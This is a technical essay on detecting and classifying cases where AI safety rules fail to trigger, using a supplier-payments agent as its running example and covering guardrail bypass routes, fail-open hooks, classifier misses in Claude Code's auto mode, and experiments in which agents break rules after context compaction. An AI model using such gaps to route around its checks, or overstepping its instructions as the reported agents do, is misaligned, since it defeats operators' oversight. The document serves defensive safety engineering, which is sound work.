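# Detecting and classifying failures of required safety rules to trigger in deployed AI systems

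## What it means for a required safety rule not to trigger

Most deployed AI systems operate under safety rules. A chatbot may have to show a crisis line when a user writes about suicide, and a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer by itself) may have to ask a person before it deletes files. Sometimes the event a rule covers occurs, but the rule doesn't trigger. The system carries on as usual, and often nobody notices. This differs from an ordinary mistake by the model because someone had foreseen the danger and adopted a rule against it.

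A *required rule* is a safety rule that an organisation adopted before an event and whose terms cover that event. A *demand* is an event to which a required rule applies, whether or not the system detects it. Industrial safety engineers use "demand" in much the same way when they estimate how likely an emergency shutdown is to fail on demand. A *miss* is a demand on which the required rule did not take effect.

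The nearest established category is *CWE-693*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software security weaknesses. It covers failures of protection mechanisms in general, and it still includes a note that researchers have not studied them comprehensively.

### The parts of a rule and its usual forms

A safety rule has four parts. The scope is the set of events the rule covers, the inputs are the facts it uses, the condition is a test on those facts, and the required action is what must happen when the test comes out true. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for agent rules that divides them in nearly the same way, into a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check tests whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement makes the user confirm. The user often sends money to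 a son called Bob, and the worry is a transfer to some other Bob. We list inputs separately because a check that receives only the name "Bob" cannot apply the condition, however carefully the condition is written.

The running example is an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. The company's written policy requires the agent to hold any payment above $10,000 until a finance manager approves it. The rule's scope is every payment the agent makes, its inputs are the amount and currency, its condition is a value above $10,000, and its required action is to hold the payment and ask for approval.

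One way the company could build that hold is with a coded rule, an ordinary program that compares two numbers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach "hooks", which are mostly scripts that run at fixed points, such as just before a command. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must always happen, "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them".

A classifier with a threshold suits rules about what text means, which a simple comparison can't check. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filter removes text graded medium or high and lets the rest through.

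A rule can also be a written instruction in the model's prompt, in which case compliance depends on the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that, without coded checks, 20% to 78% of task runs broke requirements that code could have enforced. Violations were more common on adversarial tasks and with weaker models. Coded checks prevented those violations by construction, though that result covers only requirements precise enough to turn into code.

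The remaining forms involve people. An approval gate pauses one action until someone approves it, while a referral hands the whole case to a person. Real systems combine the forms. In the design of *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), code intercepts each action the agent proposes and passes it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the code blocks the action permanently and alerts a person, with the full history attached.

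### Five places where the hold can fail

Suppose the agent is about to pay a supplier $14,000. The hold works only if five things go right in turn.

The rule has to be in force at that moment. If an engineer switched it off for a test and didn't turn it back on, or the system never loaded it, the result is a *presence failure*. A rule that exists only as text in the prompt can also be lost during context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of an agent's working text with a short summary to save space. Some systems deliberately load only some of their rules. For example, the coding-agent system in *AgentGuard* (2026) picks the category that best fits the user's instruction and loads only the guardrails for that category. If a payments agent worked this way, and a payment came up halfway through a task categorized as "correspondence", no payment rules would be loaded to check it.

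Next, the payment has to pass through the check. If the check is on the bank-transfer tool and the agent pays through a card portal, the rule is in force but the payment bypasses it. This is a *reach failure*. Varshney (2025), a moderator answering a customer on Microsoft's support forum, described a custom content filter that triggered in the test window but not when an agent called the same model. Small mistakes in a rule's settings can also cause reach failures. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a filter written as "mcp__memory" matches none of the memory server's tools because it lacks ".*" at the end, so the hook looks correct in the settings file but never runs for those tools.

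A check that examines the payment must still recognise it as one the rule covers. Suppose the invoice is for £9,000, which is worth well over $10,000. Code that ignores the currency and compares 9,000 with 10,000 will let the payment through, which is a *recognition failure*. Evidence that a check ran doesn't rule out this kind of failure. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a way for a developer to prove to outsiders that a particular guardrail ran, but warns that the guardrail may still make mistakes or be jailbroken. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues tested a control layer on simulated robots. Every command had to go through two checks to reach the robot, and the logs contained no bypasses. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, so the other 3.8% must have gone through the checks.

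A *precedence failure* occurs when another rule overrides or delays the required one. For example, the check recognises a $14,000 payment, but a list of trusted suppliers exempts the recipient, or a grace period delays the hold until after the money has gone. Access-control engineers have long planned for such conflicts. A draft standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, allows a rule to return Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable and provides for a procedure to combine the results of several rules. If that procedure ranks the supplier list's Permit above the threshold's Deny, the payment goes through.

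A subtler version occurred in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a classifier replaces the person who would approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An exemption in the policy itself is different. If the company's policy exempts payroll, the rule doesn't have to trigger on a large payroll run, so it isn't a miss when it doesn't.

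Last, a match has to produce the hold in time. If it doesn't, the case is an *action failure*. A Claude Code hook blocks a command by ending with exit code 2. Exit code 1 conventionally signals failure on Unix systems, but by default a hook that exits with 1 and prints no valid decision lets the command proceed. A script could find the $14,000 payment, print a warning, exit with 1, and still let the payment through. The payment would also go through if the script printed its refusal from a background process after Claude Code had stopped reading. The office equivalent is an alert that sits unopened in an inbox until the bank has settled the payment.

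These five classes are a working scheme assembled from published ones. Reach, recognition and action are based on AgentSpec's trigger, check and enforcement. The scheme also draws on MITRE's catalogue entries for unprotected alternate paths and incomplete lists of forbidden inputs, on the hazard categories of design analysis, and on a taxonomy of hospital alert malfunctions. A miss can have more than one cause, so it makes sense to file it under the earliest stage that failed. Repairing that stage may expose a later fault. For example, switching the hold back on may reveal that it never covered the card portal.

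### When the check itself breaks

A check can also crash or time out before it reaches a decision. If it does, a system designed to *fail open* lets the action proceed, and one designed to *fail closed* stops it. MITRE's *CWE-636* treats failing open as a weakness and says that developers usually choose it because they want to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. According to MITRE, the consequences include a false sense of security among administrators.

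Failing open is still common. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered. Anthropic warns that on most events, a hook that fails or times out does not stop the action, so a policy hook with a mistyped path "lets everything through". Since version 2.1.295 of Claude Code, users can make most command and web hooks stop the action on failure by setting the onFailure field to "block". To test this, Anthropic suggests leaving the checking script missing and asking the agent to list a directory. The listing appears as usual unless the setting is on, in which case the command stops.

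A check that breaks before it returns a result is best counted as a presence failure, because no working rule was in place at the moment of decision. Failing closed has drawbacks too. During an outage, a payments check that fails closed holds every $40 invoice along with the $14,000 one. But somebody will complain within the hour, whereas a check that fails open can stay broken for months.

### What only looks like a miss

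Many bad outcomes are not failures of a safety rule to trigger, often because no rule existed. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study of 118 failures by AI coding agents that one developer logged, nearly all within six weeks of autumn 2026. It classifies only 4 as rule violations, compared with 48 that came from stale documentation and 20 in which an agent stated a wrong fact. The log includes only failures the developer noticed, so 4 is a lower bound on the number of violations.

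Repairs made after an incident can make it hard to tell a missing rule from a failed one. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes guardrail rules from incidents and then reruns the tasks. For its coding agent, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 and then to 0. None of the 54 was a miss, because the first round had no rules. The 6 have to be classified individually, because AIR responds to a repeat incident either by adding a new rule or by refining an existing one. If it had to add a rule, no existing rule covered the event. If it refined a rule, that rule may have failed to trigger when it should have, or its terms may have been too narrow to cover the event. The payments policy is too narrow in this way, since two payments of $6,000 to one supplier on one afternoon may be an attempt to avoid the rule, but neither is above $10,000.

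A person may also override a rule after it fires. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a coding study that a research vendor ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers refused. The gate worked in every session, since it paused and asked for permission, and the weakness was in how people answered. This reading depends on who has authority under the rule. If the payments policy names the finance manager and the system accepts a junior clerk's click, that is a miss, because the required approval never took place.

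Safety rules can also trigger when they shouldn't. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) includes an error analysis of AGrail, a guardrail that judges an agent's actions from text, and most of the errors were false alarms. In 15 cases, AGrail flagged harmless diagnostic commands as threats because they contained words such as "error" or "log", and in 3 it raised an alarm although the agent had refused the request or had not carried it out. False alarms waste time and teach people to click through warnings, but they are not failures to trigger, because the rule was not required to trigger in those cases.

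The last case that resembles a failure to trigger is a rule that triggers correctly but is too weak. Claude Code scans what its agent reads for hidden instructions from attackers. When it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's text and passes the material along. If the agent reads the warning and obeys the attacker anyway, the rule did not fail to trigger, because it required only the warning. MITRE calls such protection "insufficient". It calls protection "missing" when no mechanism exists and "ignored" when developers left the mechanism off some path through the code. Only "ignored" protection matches a class of miss, which is reach.

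### Showing that the rule was required

Evidence that a rule was required to trigger has to come from a text that was in force at the time, such as a policy, configuration file, system prompt or published commitment. A feeling after an accident that some rule must have covered it is not enough. Suppose a company lowered the payment threshold for a rule from $25,000 to $10,000 on 3 March. The rule was not required to trigger for an $18,000 payment made on 1 March, even though the current policy would cover it.

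The text of the rule also has to be separate from the mechanism that enforces it. If the payments rule is stated only in a line of code that compares two numbers on the bank-transfer tool, then the rule does not cover the card portal or the invoice in pounds, and reach and recognition failures become impossible by definition. There has to be an independent record of what the code was for, though a sentence in a policy is enough.

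It can be harder to establish which version of a safety mechanism was running on a given date than which policy was in force. A Claude Code hook on shell commands also covers commands started through a separate monitoring tool, but only from version 2.1.314, so the same settings file gives different protection on two machines if one runs an earlier version. For hosted classifiers, the version history may not be public. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, Microsoft can retune the models behind its content filter without changing the interface version, and it publishes no changelog for them. A customer can then show which severity levels the filter was set to remove on a given day, but not which version of the classifier graded the content.

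### A flag with nothing after it

The hardest case to classify is one in which the system detects the event but does nothing about it. For example, the $14,000 payment turns red on a monitoring screen but is still sent.

Engineers often build detection and intervention as separate parts. In the robot framework of Qin and colleagues, one function monitors signals while an action runs, and another chooses whether to continue, pause, stop, roll back or hand over to a person. The first function can correctly detect a problem and the second can still choose to continue. Whether a required rule failed to trigger therefore depends on the text of the adopted policy. For example, a payment system might mark a large payment but not hold it. If the policy has one rule for marking large payments and another for holding them, the marking rule triggered and the holding rule failed to trigger. If a single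 rule requires both steps, that rule failed to trigger, and the failure is classified as an action failure. If the company only adopted a rule to mark such payments, no rule failed to trigger, and the problem is a weak rule.

The event counts as two demands and one miss if the requirement is read as two rules, but as one demand and one miss if it is read as one. Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore state where one rule ends and the next begins. The wording of the holding rule also affects the count. If the flag fails to appear, a duty to hold "payments above $10,000" still creates a demand, but a duty to hold "flagged payments" does not.

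### Miss rate, and why silence is ambiguous

The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by the total number of demands. For example, the payments agent might make 5,000 payments in a month, 40 of them above $10,000.

| | Rule held the payment | Rule did not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 (demand) | 36 | 4 (misses) |
| $10,000 or less (no demand) | 12 (false alarms) | 4,948 |

The miss rate is 4 / (36 + 4), or 10%. The *firing rate*, how often the rule activates in a given period, rightly or wrongly, is 48 a month. It leaves out the misses in the top right-hand cell, so it can't show how often the rule fails to trigger when required, though people often quote it as if it could. In its article on auto mode, for example, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer include a denial by the classifier, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is doing real work.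 That may be true, but the figure is compatible with any miss rate below 100%.

A miss rate also applies only to the set of demands it was measured on. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% for the auto mode classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The classifier later blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study, a miss rate of 11%. On attacks built by Apollo Research, a safety company, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, though Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the rate on real traffic. The 17% comes closest to ordinary use, but it rests on about nine misses, so chance alone leaves a range of very roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 cases from actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude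 demands that nobody noticed.

That gap is hard to close because a miss looks to the operator like a case where the rule correctly did not trigger. In the payments table, the operator knows about 48 holds. The other 4,952 payments went through without a hold, and the 4 misses among them look exactly like the 4,948 that were fine. Microsoft's filter creates the same ambiguity. The response arrives with status code 200, the web's ordinary signal for success, both when the filter found nothing wrong and when it was down and checked nothing. Only an error message inside the response distinguishes the two cases, so an application that reads the status code alone will treat them as the same.

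A period in which a rule never triggers is stronger evidence of a failure when more triggering events were expected. If a rule must hold large payments, and these arrive independently and average 40 a month, a month with none is almost impossible, so a month without holds means that something is broken. If they average one every two months, about 61% of months contain none, so a month without holds doesn't show whether the rule is working.

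## Checking from the design whether a rule can fire

An operator who sees no holds for a month can't tell from that alone whether a rule works. But some rules can never fire, and an analyst can often find these in the design before the first payment goes out. Most of the methods for finding them predate language models and come from aviation safety, medical expert systems, formal verification and software testing.

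### Deriving demands from hazards

To check whether a rule fires when it must, an analyst needs a list of the situations that require it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, produces such a list. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the system as controllers and the processes they control, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one. A controller can be a person, a machine or a program. It chooses commands using an internal picture of what it controls, called a process model, which it updates from feedback.

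There are four types of unsafe control action: the controller does not give a needed command; it gives a command that itself causes a hazard; it gives a command too early, too late or out of order; or it stops a command too soon or continues it too long. Leveson and Thomas describe these categories as provably complete. In their main example, an aircraft's automatic brake is armed but does not brake during the landing roll. Inverting that statement gives the requirement that the brake must engage during the landing roll when armed.

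The same steps work for the payments agent. The hazard is that a large payment leaves the company without approval, the controller is the payment check, and its command is "hold". The analyst writes, "The check does not hold a payment when the payment is worth more than $10,000 and no finance manager has approved it." The words after "when" describe a demand, and changing "does not hold" to "must hold" gives the company's rule. When the analyst considers timing, they add a deadline that the policy left out. The check must hold the payment before the bank settles it, because a later hold is useless.

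The words after "when" have to describe the true state of the world, not the controller's reading of it. Leveson and Thomas would reject "when the check misreads the amount as small", because a misreading is a cause of the failure and belongs in the next step. The £9,000 invoice therefore counts as a demand even though the code reads it as 9,000 dollars.

STPA starts from hazards, so it also finds dangerous situations that no rule covers, such as the two $6,000 payments on one afternoon. These situations are gaps in the policy and don't count as demands.

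In the last step, the analyst works backward from each unsafe action to its possible causes. For example, the automatic brake might fail to engage because the wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the controller registers the aircraft as stopped. The handbook's lists of causes include all five classes of miss. A controller may be switched off (presence), may never receive feedback about the event (reach) or may process that feedback incorrectly (recognition). A conflicting command or a wrong priority scheme may override the controller's command (precedence), or the command may never arrive (action).

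Under STPA, an analyst may not remove an entry from the list because a backup exists, such as the bank's own fraud check. STPA assumes the worst case, in which the backup also fails, so it shows what could go wrong but not how often. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI and notes that it also works on deployed systems. The result depends on the quality of the drawing. If the analyst leaves out the card portal, for example, the list will probably contain no card payments.

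### Comparing the rules with one another

Once the demands are known, the rules need checking. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982) described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at a Stanford cancer clinic on experimental treatments. They wanted the program partly because even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors.

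The program gathers all the rules that decide the same thing, such as the dose of one drug in one treatment. It then builds a table with a row for every combination of conditions and looks for four faults:

- **Conflict:** two rules succeed in the same situation but give different results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the broader rule succeeds whenever the narrower one does.
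- **Missing rule:** a situation requires a result, but no rule supplies it.

For one drug, seven rules and three conditions produced eight combinations. The program found one conflict, one redundancy and two combinations with no rule. It also suggested rules that the clinic's cancer specialist had overlooked. An expert still had to judge each warning, because some combinations made no medical sense and redundancy is often harmless.

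*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes a later program, CHECK, which added searches for circular rules and for unreachable and dead-end clauses. A safety rule is unreachable if no event can make it fire. This can happen because its condition is impossible to meet, for instance if it requires the currency code "DOLLARS" when every invoice has "USD", or because an earlier rule handles every case it would match.

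Suppose the company's engineers build the payment check as an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides:

1. Pay approved vendors.
2. Hold payments above $10,000.
3. Hold payments to new bank accounts.

If nothing matches, the agent pays. The written policy still requires a hold on every payment above $10,000 and does not exempt approved vendors. A table in the style of Suwa and colleagues has eight rows.

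| Approved vendor | Above $10,000 | New account | Matching rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1, 2, 3 | Pay |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1, 2 | Pay |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1, 3 | Pay |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | Pay |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2, 3 | Hold |
| No | Yes | No | 2 | Hold |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | Hold |
| No | No | No | None | Pay |

The top three rows contain conflicts. In two of them, the payment is above $10,000, so the policy requires a hold, but the agent would pay anyway. These are precedence failures, and they are visible before the system has handled any invoices. The other conflict is over a small payment to an approved vendor's new bank account. The finance manager has to decide whether approving a vendor also means trusting any new account it gives.

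The table also shows that the approved-vendor rule only cancels holds. The agent pays by default, so the rule changes the outcome only when another rule would have held the payment.

If the company later adds a fourth rule at the end, "refer payments above $50,000 to the chief financial officer", that rule will be unreachable because every such payment will already have matched the vendor rule or the $10,000 rule.

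Some designs make the outcome independent of rule order. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system in which any rule that denies an action overrides every rule that allows it. A default applies if no rule does either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests a simpler arrangement for an airline booking agent, in which checks run in sequence and the first rejection blocks the action. Passing one check does not excuse the action from the next. Under either design, the approved-vendor rule could not cancel a hold. A genuine exemption, such as payroll, would have to be part of the hold rule's own condition, where a reviewer can see it.

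Full tables quickly become too large to manage. Three yes-or-no conditions give 8 rows, but 20 give more than a million. Suwa and colleagues kept theirs small by making a separate table for each decision, which works only if the rules are sorted into the right tables. Most of the conflicts and redundancies they found in ONCOCIN arose because a rule had the wrong context and so ended up in the wrong table.

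### When a property holds because nothing happens

Model checking goes further than a table because it covers sequences of events. A program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. A standard example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which logicians write as

AG(request → AF grant)

AG means "at every point of every run", and AF means "on every run from here, sooner or later".

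An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a model in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies any rule that begins "if a request is sent". Beer and colleagues called this vacuous satisfaction and in 1997 described a way to detect it automatically. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* later extended the method to a richer logic.

Suppose an engineer checks the property "every payment above $10,000 leads to a hold" using agent settings copied from a test environment with a spending limit of $5,000. The property passes because the agent can't make a payment above $10,000, so it would pass even if the hold rule did not exist.

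To check for this, the engineer replaces "a hold" with something impossible and runs the check again. The new property, "every payment above $10,000 leads to something impossible", is true only if no such payment ever occurs. If it passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a large payment, and because the original property passed, that payment leads to a hold. This run, called a *witness*, gives the engineer a concrete case of the rule firing.

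Ordinary test results can be vacuous too. Wang and colleagues tested their rule language, AgentSpec, on 25 kinds of risky code. In two categories, the agent ran 58 programs and the rules flagged none of them. The researchers read the programs and found that the agent hadn't written the faulty code it was asked for, so there was nothing to flag. In a third category, deleting sensitive files, the agent refused all 30 tasks and ran no code. Each of these rules had zero misses out of zero demands, so the tests don't show whether it can fire.

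A witness proves only that the rule fires in the model. If the engineer left the card portal out of the model, the checker will find a witness on the bank-transfer route and report no problem.

### What a test suite leaves out

Most companies test their rules rather than model-check them, and they need some way to judge whether the tests are thorough. The simplest measure is *rule coverage*, the share of rules that fire at least once during the tests. *Condition coverage* is stricter and requires each condition to come out both true and false at least once. The company might test its three-rule list with four payments:

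| Test payment | Rule that decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $500 to an approved vendor, known account | Approved vendor | Pay |
| $14,000 to another vendor, known account | Above $10,000 | Hold |
| $2,000 to another vendor, new account | New account | Hold |
| $300 to another vendor, known account | None | Pay |

The first three payments fire all three rules, so rule coverage is 100%. The $300 payment completes condition coverage, because it is the only one for which the new-account condition is evaluated and is false. Every test gives the outcome the policy requires. Yet the tests miss that the agent will pay $50,000 to an approved vendor without a hold, because none of them combines an approved vendor with a large amount.

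*Mutation testing* can reveal that gap. A tool makes a small change to the rules, producing a "mutant", and reruns the tests. The suite detects the mutant if at least one test gives a different outcome; otherwise, the tests do not distinguish the changed rules from the original ones. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

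Deleting each rule in turn and swapping each pair of neighbouring rules gives five simple mutants. The four tests detect the deletion of either hold rule. Swapping the two hold rules doesn't change any payment, so that mutant doesn't count. The tests miss the other two mutants, which can change payments. One deletes the approved-vendor rule and the other swaps it with the $10,000 rule, so the mutation score is 2 out of 4.

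One new test, $50,000 to an approved vendor with a known account, detects both mutants. The original list pays it, but both mutants hold it, as the policy requires. Mutation testing finds a payment that two versions of the rules treat differently, but someone still has to look up the correct outcome in the policy. A tester who records what the current system does will write "pay" as the expected result, and the test will then fail when someone fixes the fault.

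Mutation scores also depend on which changes the tool tries. All five tests would still pass if the threshold were raised to $12,000, because none of the test amounts lies between $10,000 and $12,000. And a perfect score on a developer's machine doesn't show that the live system loaded the same rules. Tests planted in live systems address that gap.

### Every route through the check

None of this helps with a payment that never reaches the check. To rule out reach failures, a design needs *complete mediation*, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It requires the system to check every access to every protected object. For the payments agent, every route to the company's money must go through the check.

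AI agents make this hard because they can write and run programs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to commit code and runs the script later. A check on the agent's tools detects only that the agent ran a script. ActPlane therefore places the check in the operating system's kernel, where it also detects the actions of scripts and of the programs they start.

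ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of its configured hooks, but a rule that matches the program "git" will miss a custom program that does the same job. This is a recognition failure rather than a reach failure, because the custom program's file and network activity remains visible, and a rule about that activity could still catch it.

*ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a company report on approvals for agents, lists routes around an approval check that designers tend to forget, including retries, spare credentials, direct calls to a service's programming interface and background workers. It recommends that an operator try calling the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then switch the check off and confirm that nothing else can send the action. It also warns against claiming coverage of routes that the check doesn't cover. The report acknowledges that ZeroGate's research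 version would not stop a hostile program that held the right credentials.

Palumbo and colleagues say enforcement depends on both mediation and the facts supplied to the rules describing events faithfully. FORGE treats any fact it cannot establish as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule uses it. Suppose a rule denies payments above $10,000 that have no approval. If the approval record is missing, the system blocks a legitimate payment and someone complains. If the amount is missing, the payment does not count as above $10,000, and it goes through.

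### Rules in ordinary language

Tables, model checkers and mutants all need rules with exact conditions, but most instructions to AI agents are ordinary prose. To measure how large this obstacle is, Zheng and colleagues took 2,116 statements from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects that use coding agents. They classed 1,361 as policies, which are statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes".

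The other 83% concerned things a computer can observe, but only 26.4% of those named every command, path and pattern that a check would need. "Never push to main directly" names everything needed, while "Run the full test suite before committing" omits the command that runs the tests. "Do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved in the current task. Overall, an engineer could turn roughly one policy in five into a check from its text alone. Most of these policies concern software development, so the share for safety rules in other fields may be quite different.

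Reddy and colleagues write checks only for rules that code can evaluate from the proposed action and the current records, and leave out rules that need legal interpretation or human judgment. A more ambitious approach is to have a language model translate rules written in prose into executable ones.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) turns written policies into checkable rules for an assistant in a car. One policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close all windows that are more than 20% open. At the start of each conversation, a language model splits the policy text into single rules. It then converts each rule that depends on the car's state into a fixed form that specifies which tool to read, which fields to compare, the threshold, and the action for each match. With the windows 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule produces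 two obligations, to close the driver's window and the passenger's. An engineer can test a rule in this form at 19%, 20% and 21%. But the model translates the policy again in each conversation, so test results from one conversation may not apply to the next.

ActPlane has the agent write the concrete rule because the agent has already read the project and knows, for example, which command runs the tests. An agent that misunderstands a policy may write a rule that is too weak. Rules loaded before the agent starts therefore take priority, and the agent cannot loosen them. Zheng and colleagues offer safety guarantees only for those earlier rules and describe the agent's own rules as help with compliance.

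Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules and examined what went wrong. Some rules covered only the examples in the prompt, such as one about deleting critical configuration files that missed files similar to those the prompt had named. A rule about misplacing lit candles didn't check whether the robot was holding a lit candle. For self-driving cars, a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane, although the law covered every lane. The model also made one rule too broad, turning a warning about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, even onto houseplants.

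The rate at which the generated rules missed risky cases is harder to establish. For code, the rules caught 87.26% of risky cases. For household robots, Wang and colleagues give 95.56% both as the rules' precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and as the share of risky cases caught. But they also give a recall of 70.96%, and recall is the share of risky cases caught, so the miss rate could be about 4% or about 29%.

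Translation can also weaken what a rule requires. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) translates written access policies for an existing enforcement engine. The engine doesn't check conditions, and it enforces duties stated with "must" only as permissions. For example, "the finance manager must approve payments above $10,000" would become "the finance manager may approve payments above $10,000", so payments would not wait for approval. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that a compact rule language may be unable to express time limits, and that ambiguous wording can produce incomplete or wrong rules.

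One safeguard is back-translation, which translates the finished rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. In the access-control work, this check caught 26 of 31 translation errors, or 24 when a model from a different family judged the comparison. In the errors it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, so a human reviewer could easily overlook them too.

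If a condition is lost when the policy is translated into a rule, the other design checks can't detect the loss. The table will be complete, the witness will exist and the mutation score may be perfect, even though the rule differs from the one the company adopted. The tests need to be written from the policy text, preferably by someone who has not seen the translated rule. For the approval policy, testing a single $14,000 payment that nobody approves would be enough to show that "must" had been translated as "may".

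## Experiments on rules that a language model must remember

Many safety rules exist only as sentences in the text that a language model reads, so an analyst can't check them with a table or a mutation tool. The main way to learn whether such a rule triggers is to put a model in a situation where it should. Researchers have tested what happens when the rule disappears from the text and when it stays there as the conversation grows.

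### How a written rule reaches a decision

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time an agent has to act, the program around the model, usually called the harness, assembles one text and sends it to the model. This text normally contains the operator's system message, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and the latest request. A written rule can affect the action only if it is in that text.

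Suppose the payments agent gets its $10,000 rule from a policy file that it opens in the morning. By the forty-fifth invoice, the accumulated text has almost filled the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually start context compaction when the window is 90–95% full. The harness has a model summarise the work, discards the old text and continues from the summary. The summary might record that the agent has paid 45 of 60 invoices and should open number 46 next. If it leaves out the $10,000 rule, the next call contains no instruction to hold a $14,000 payment.

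*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes three ways a rule can get lost while the harness assembles the text. In *eviction*, the rule disappears. In *semantic weakening*, a looser version replaces it, so "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" might become "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". In *misbinding*, the words remain but apply to something else, as when "don't pay this supplier" ends up next to a different supplier's name. All three are best counted as presence failures, because the rule the organisation adopted is no longer in force when the model decides. A weakened rule is harder to notice than a missing one, since anyone who searches the text will find something that looks like the rule.

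### Chen's experiment on deleted rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often compaction leads an agent to break a rule. Each test session begins by giving the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work then fills the context. The agent next receives a request that would break the rule, along with everything it needs to carry out the request. It responds with a single simulated tool call, which a program grades. For example, an email counts as a violation if the recipient's address is outside the company's domain.

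Five of the nine tasks use company-specific rules that restrict external email, the language of emails, the channel for status reports, the region for database work, and purchases above $100. The other four use general safety norms against destroying a production database, reading a private access key, disclosing a customer's social security number, or switching off audit logs.

Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. Three of the conditions involve an attacker. The other four have 189 sessions each, 27 per model. The main measure is the rise in violations that compaction causes:

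decay = v(compacted history + request) − v(full history + same request)

Here v is the share of sessions in which the agent breaks the rule. Every session contains one demand, so when a rule has been given, v is close to a miss rate.

| Violations (%) | DeepSeek-V4 | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37 | 44 | 48 | 48 | 33 | 56 | 63 | 47 |
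| Rule visible, full history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After compaction | 59 | 0 | 30 | 59 | 19 | 41 | 4 | 30 |
| After compaction, rule re-inserted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model broke a rule while the full history containing it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. For comparison, with no rule at all (top row), the models carried out the forbidden action only 47% of the time.

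DeepSeek-V4 committed 16 violations in 27 sessions after compaction, compared with 10 in 27 sessions with no rule. Chen suggests that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it, but chance could explain this gap. There is much stronger evidence for the overall effect, a decay of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43) in a larger run with five models and six repetitions of each task.

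Chen then had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 sessions where the summary dropped it. Those totals include sessions from two of the attack conditions, but a separate check of 81 ordinary compaction sessions gave nearly the same rates (0% of 18 and 40% of 63). The check used a majority vote of three judges, but one of them labelled every summary as having dropped the rule, which weakens the vote.

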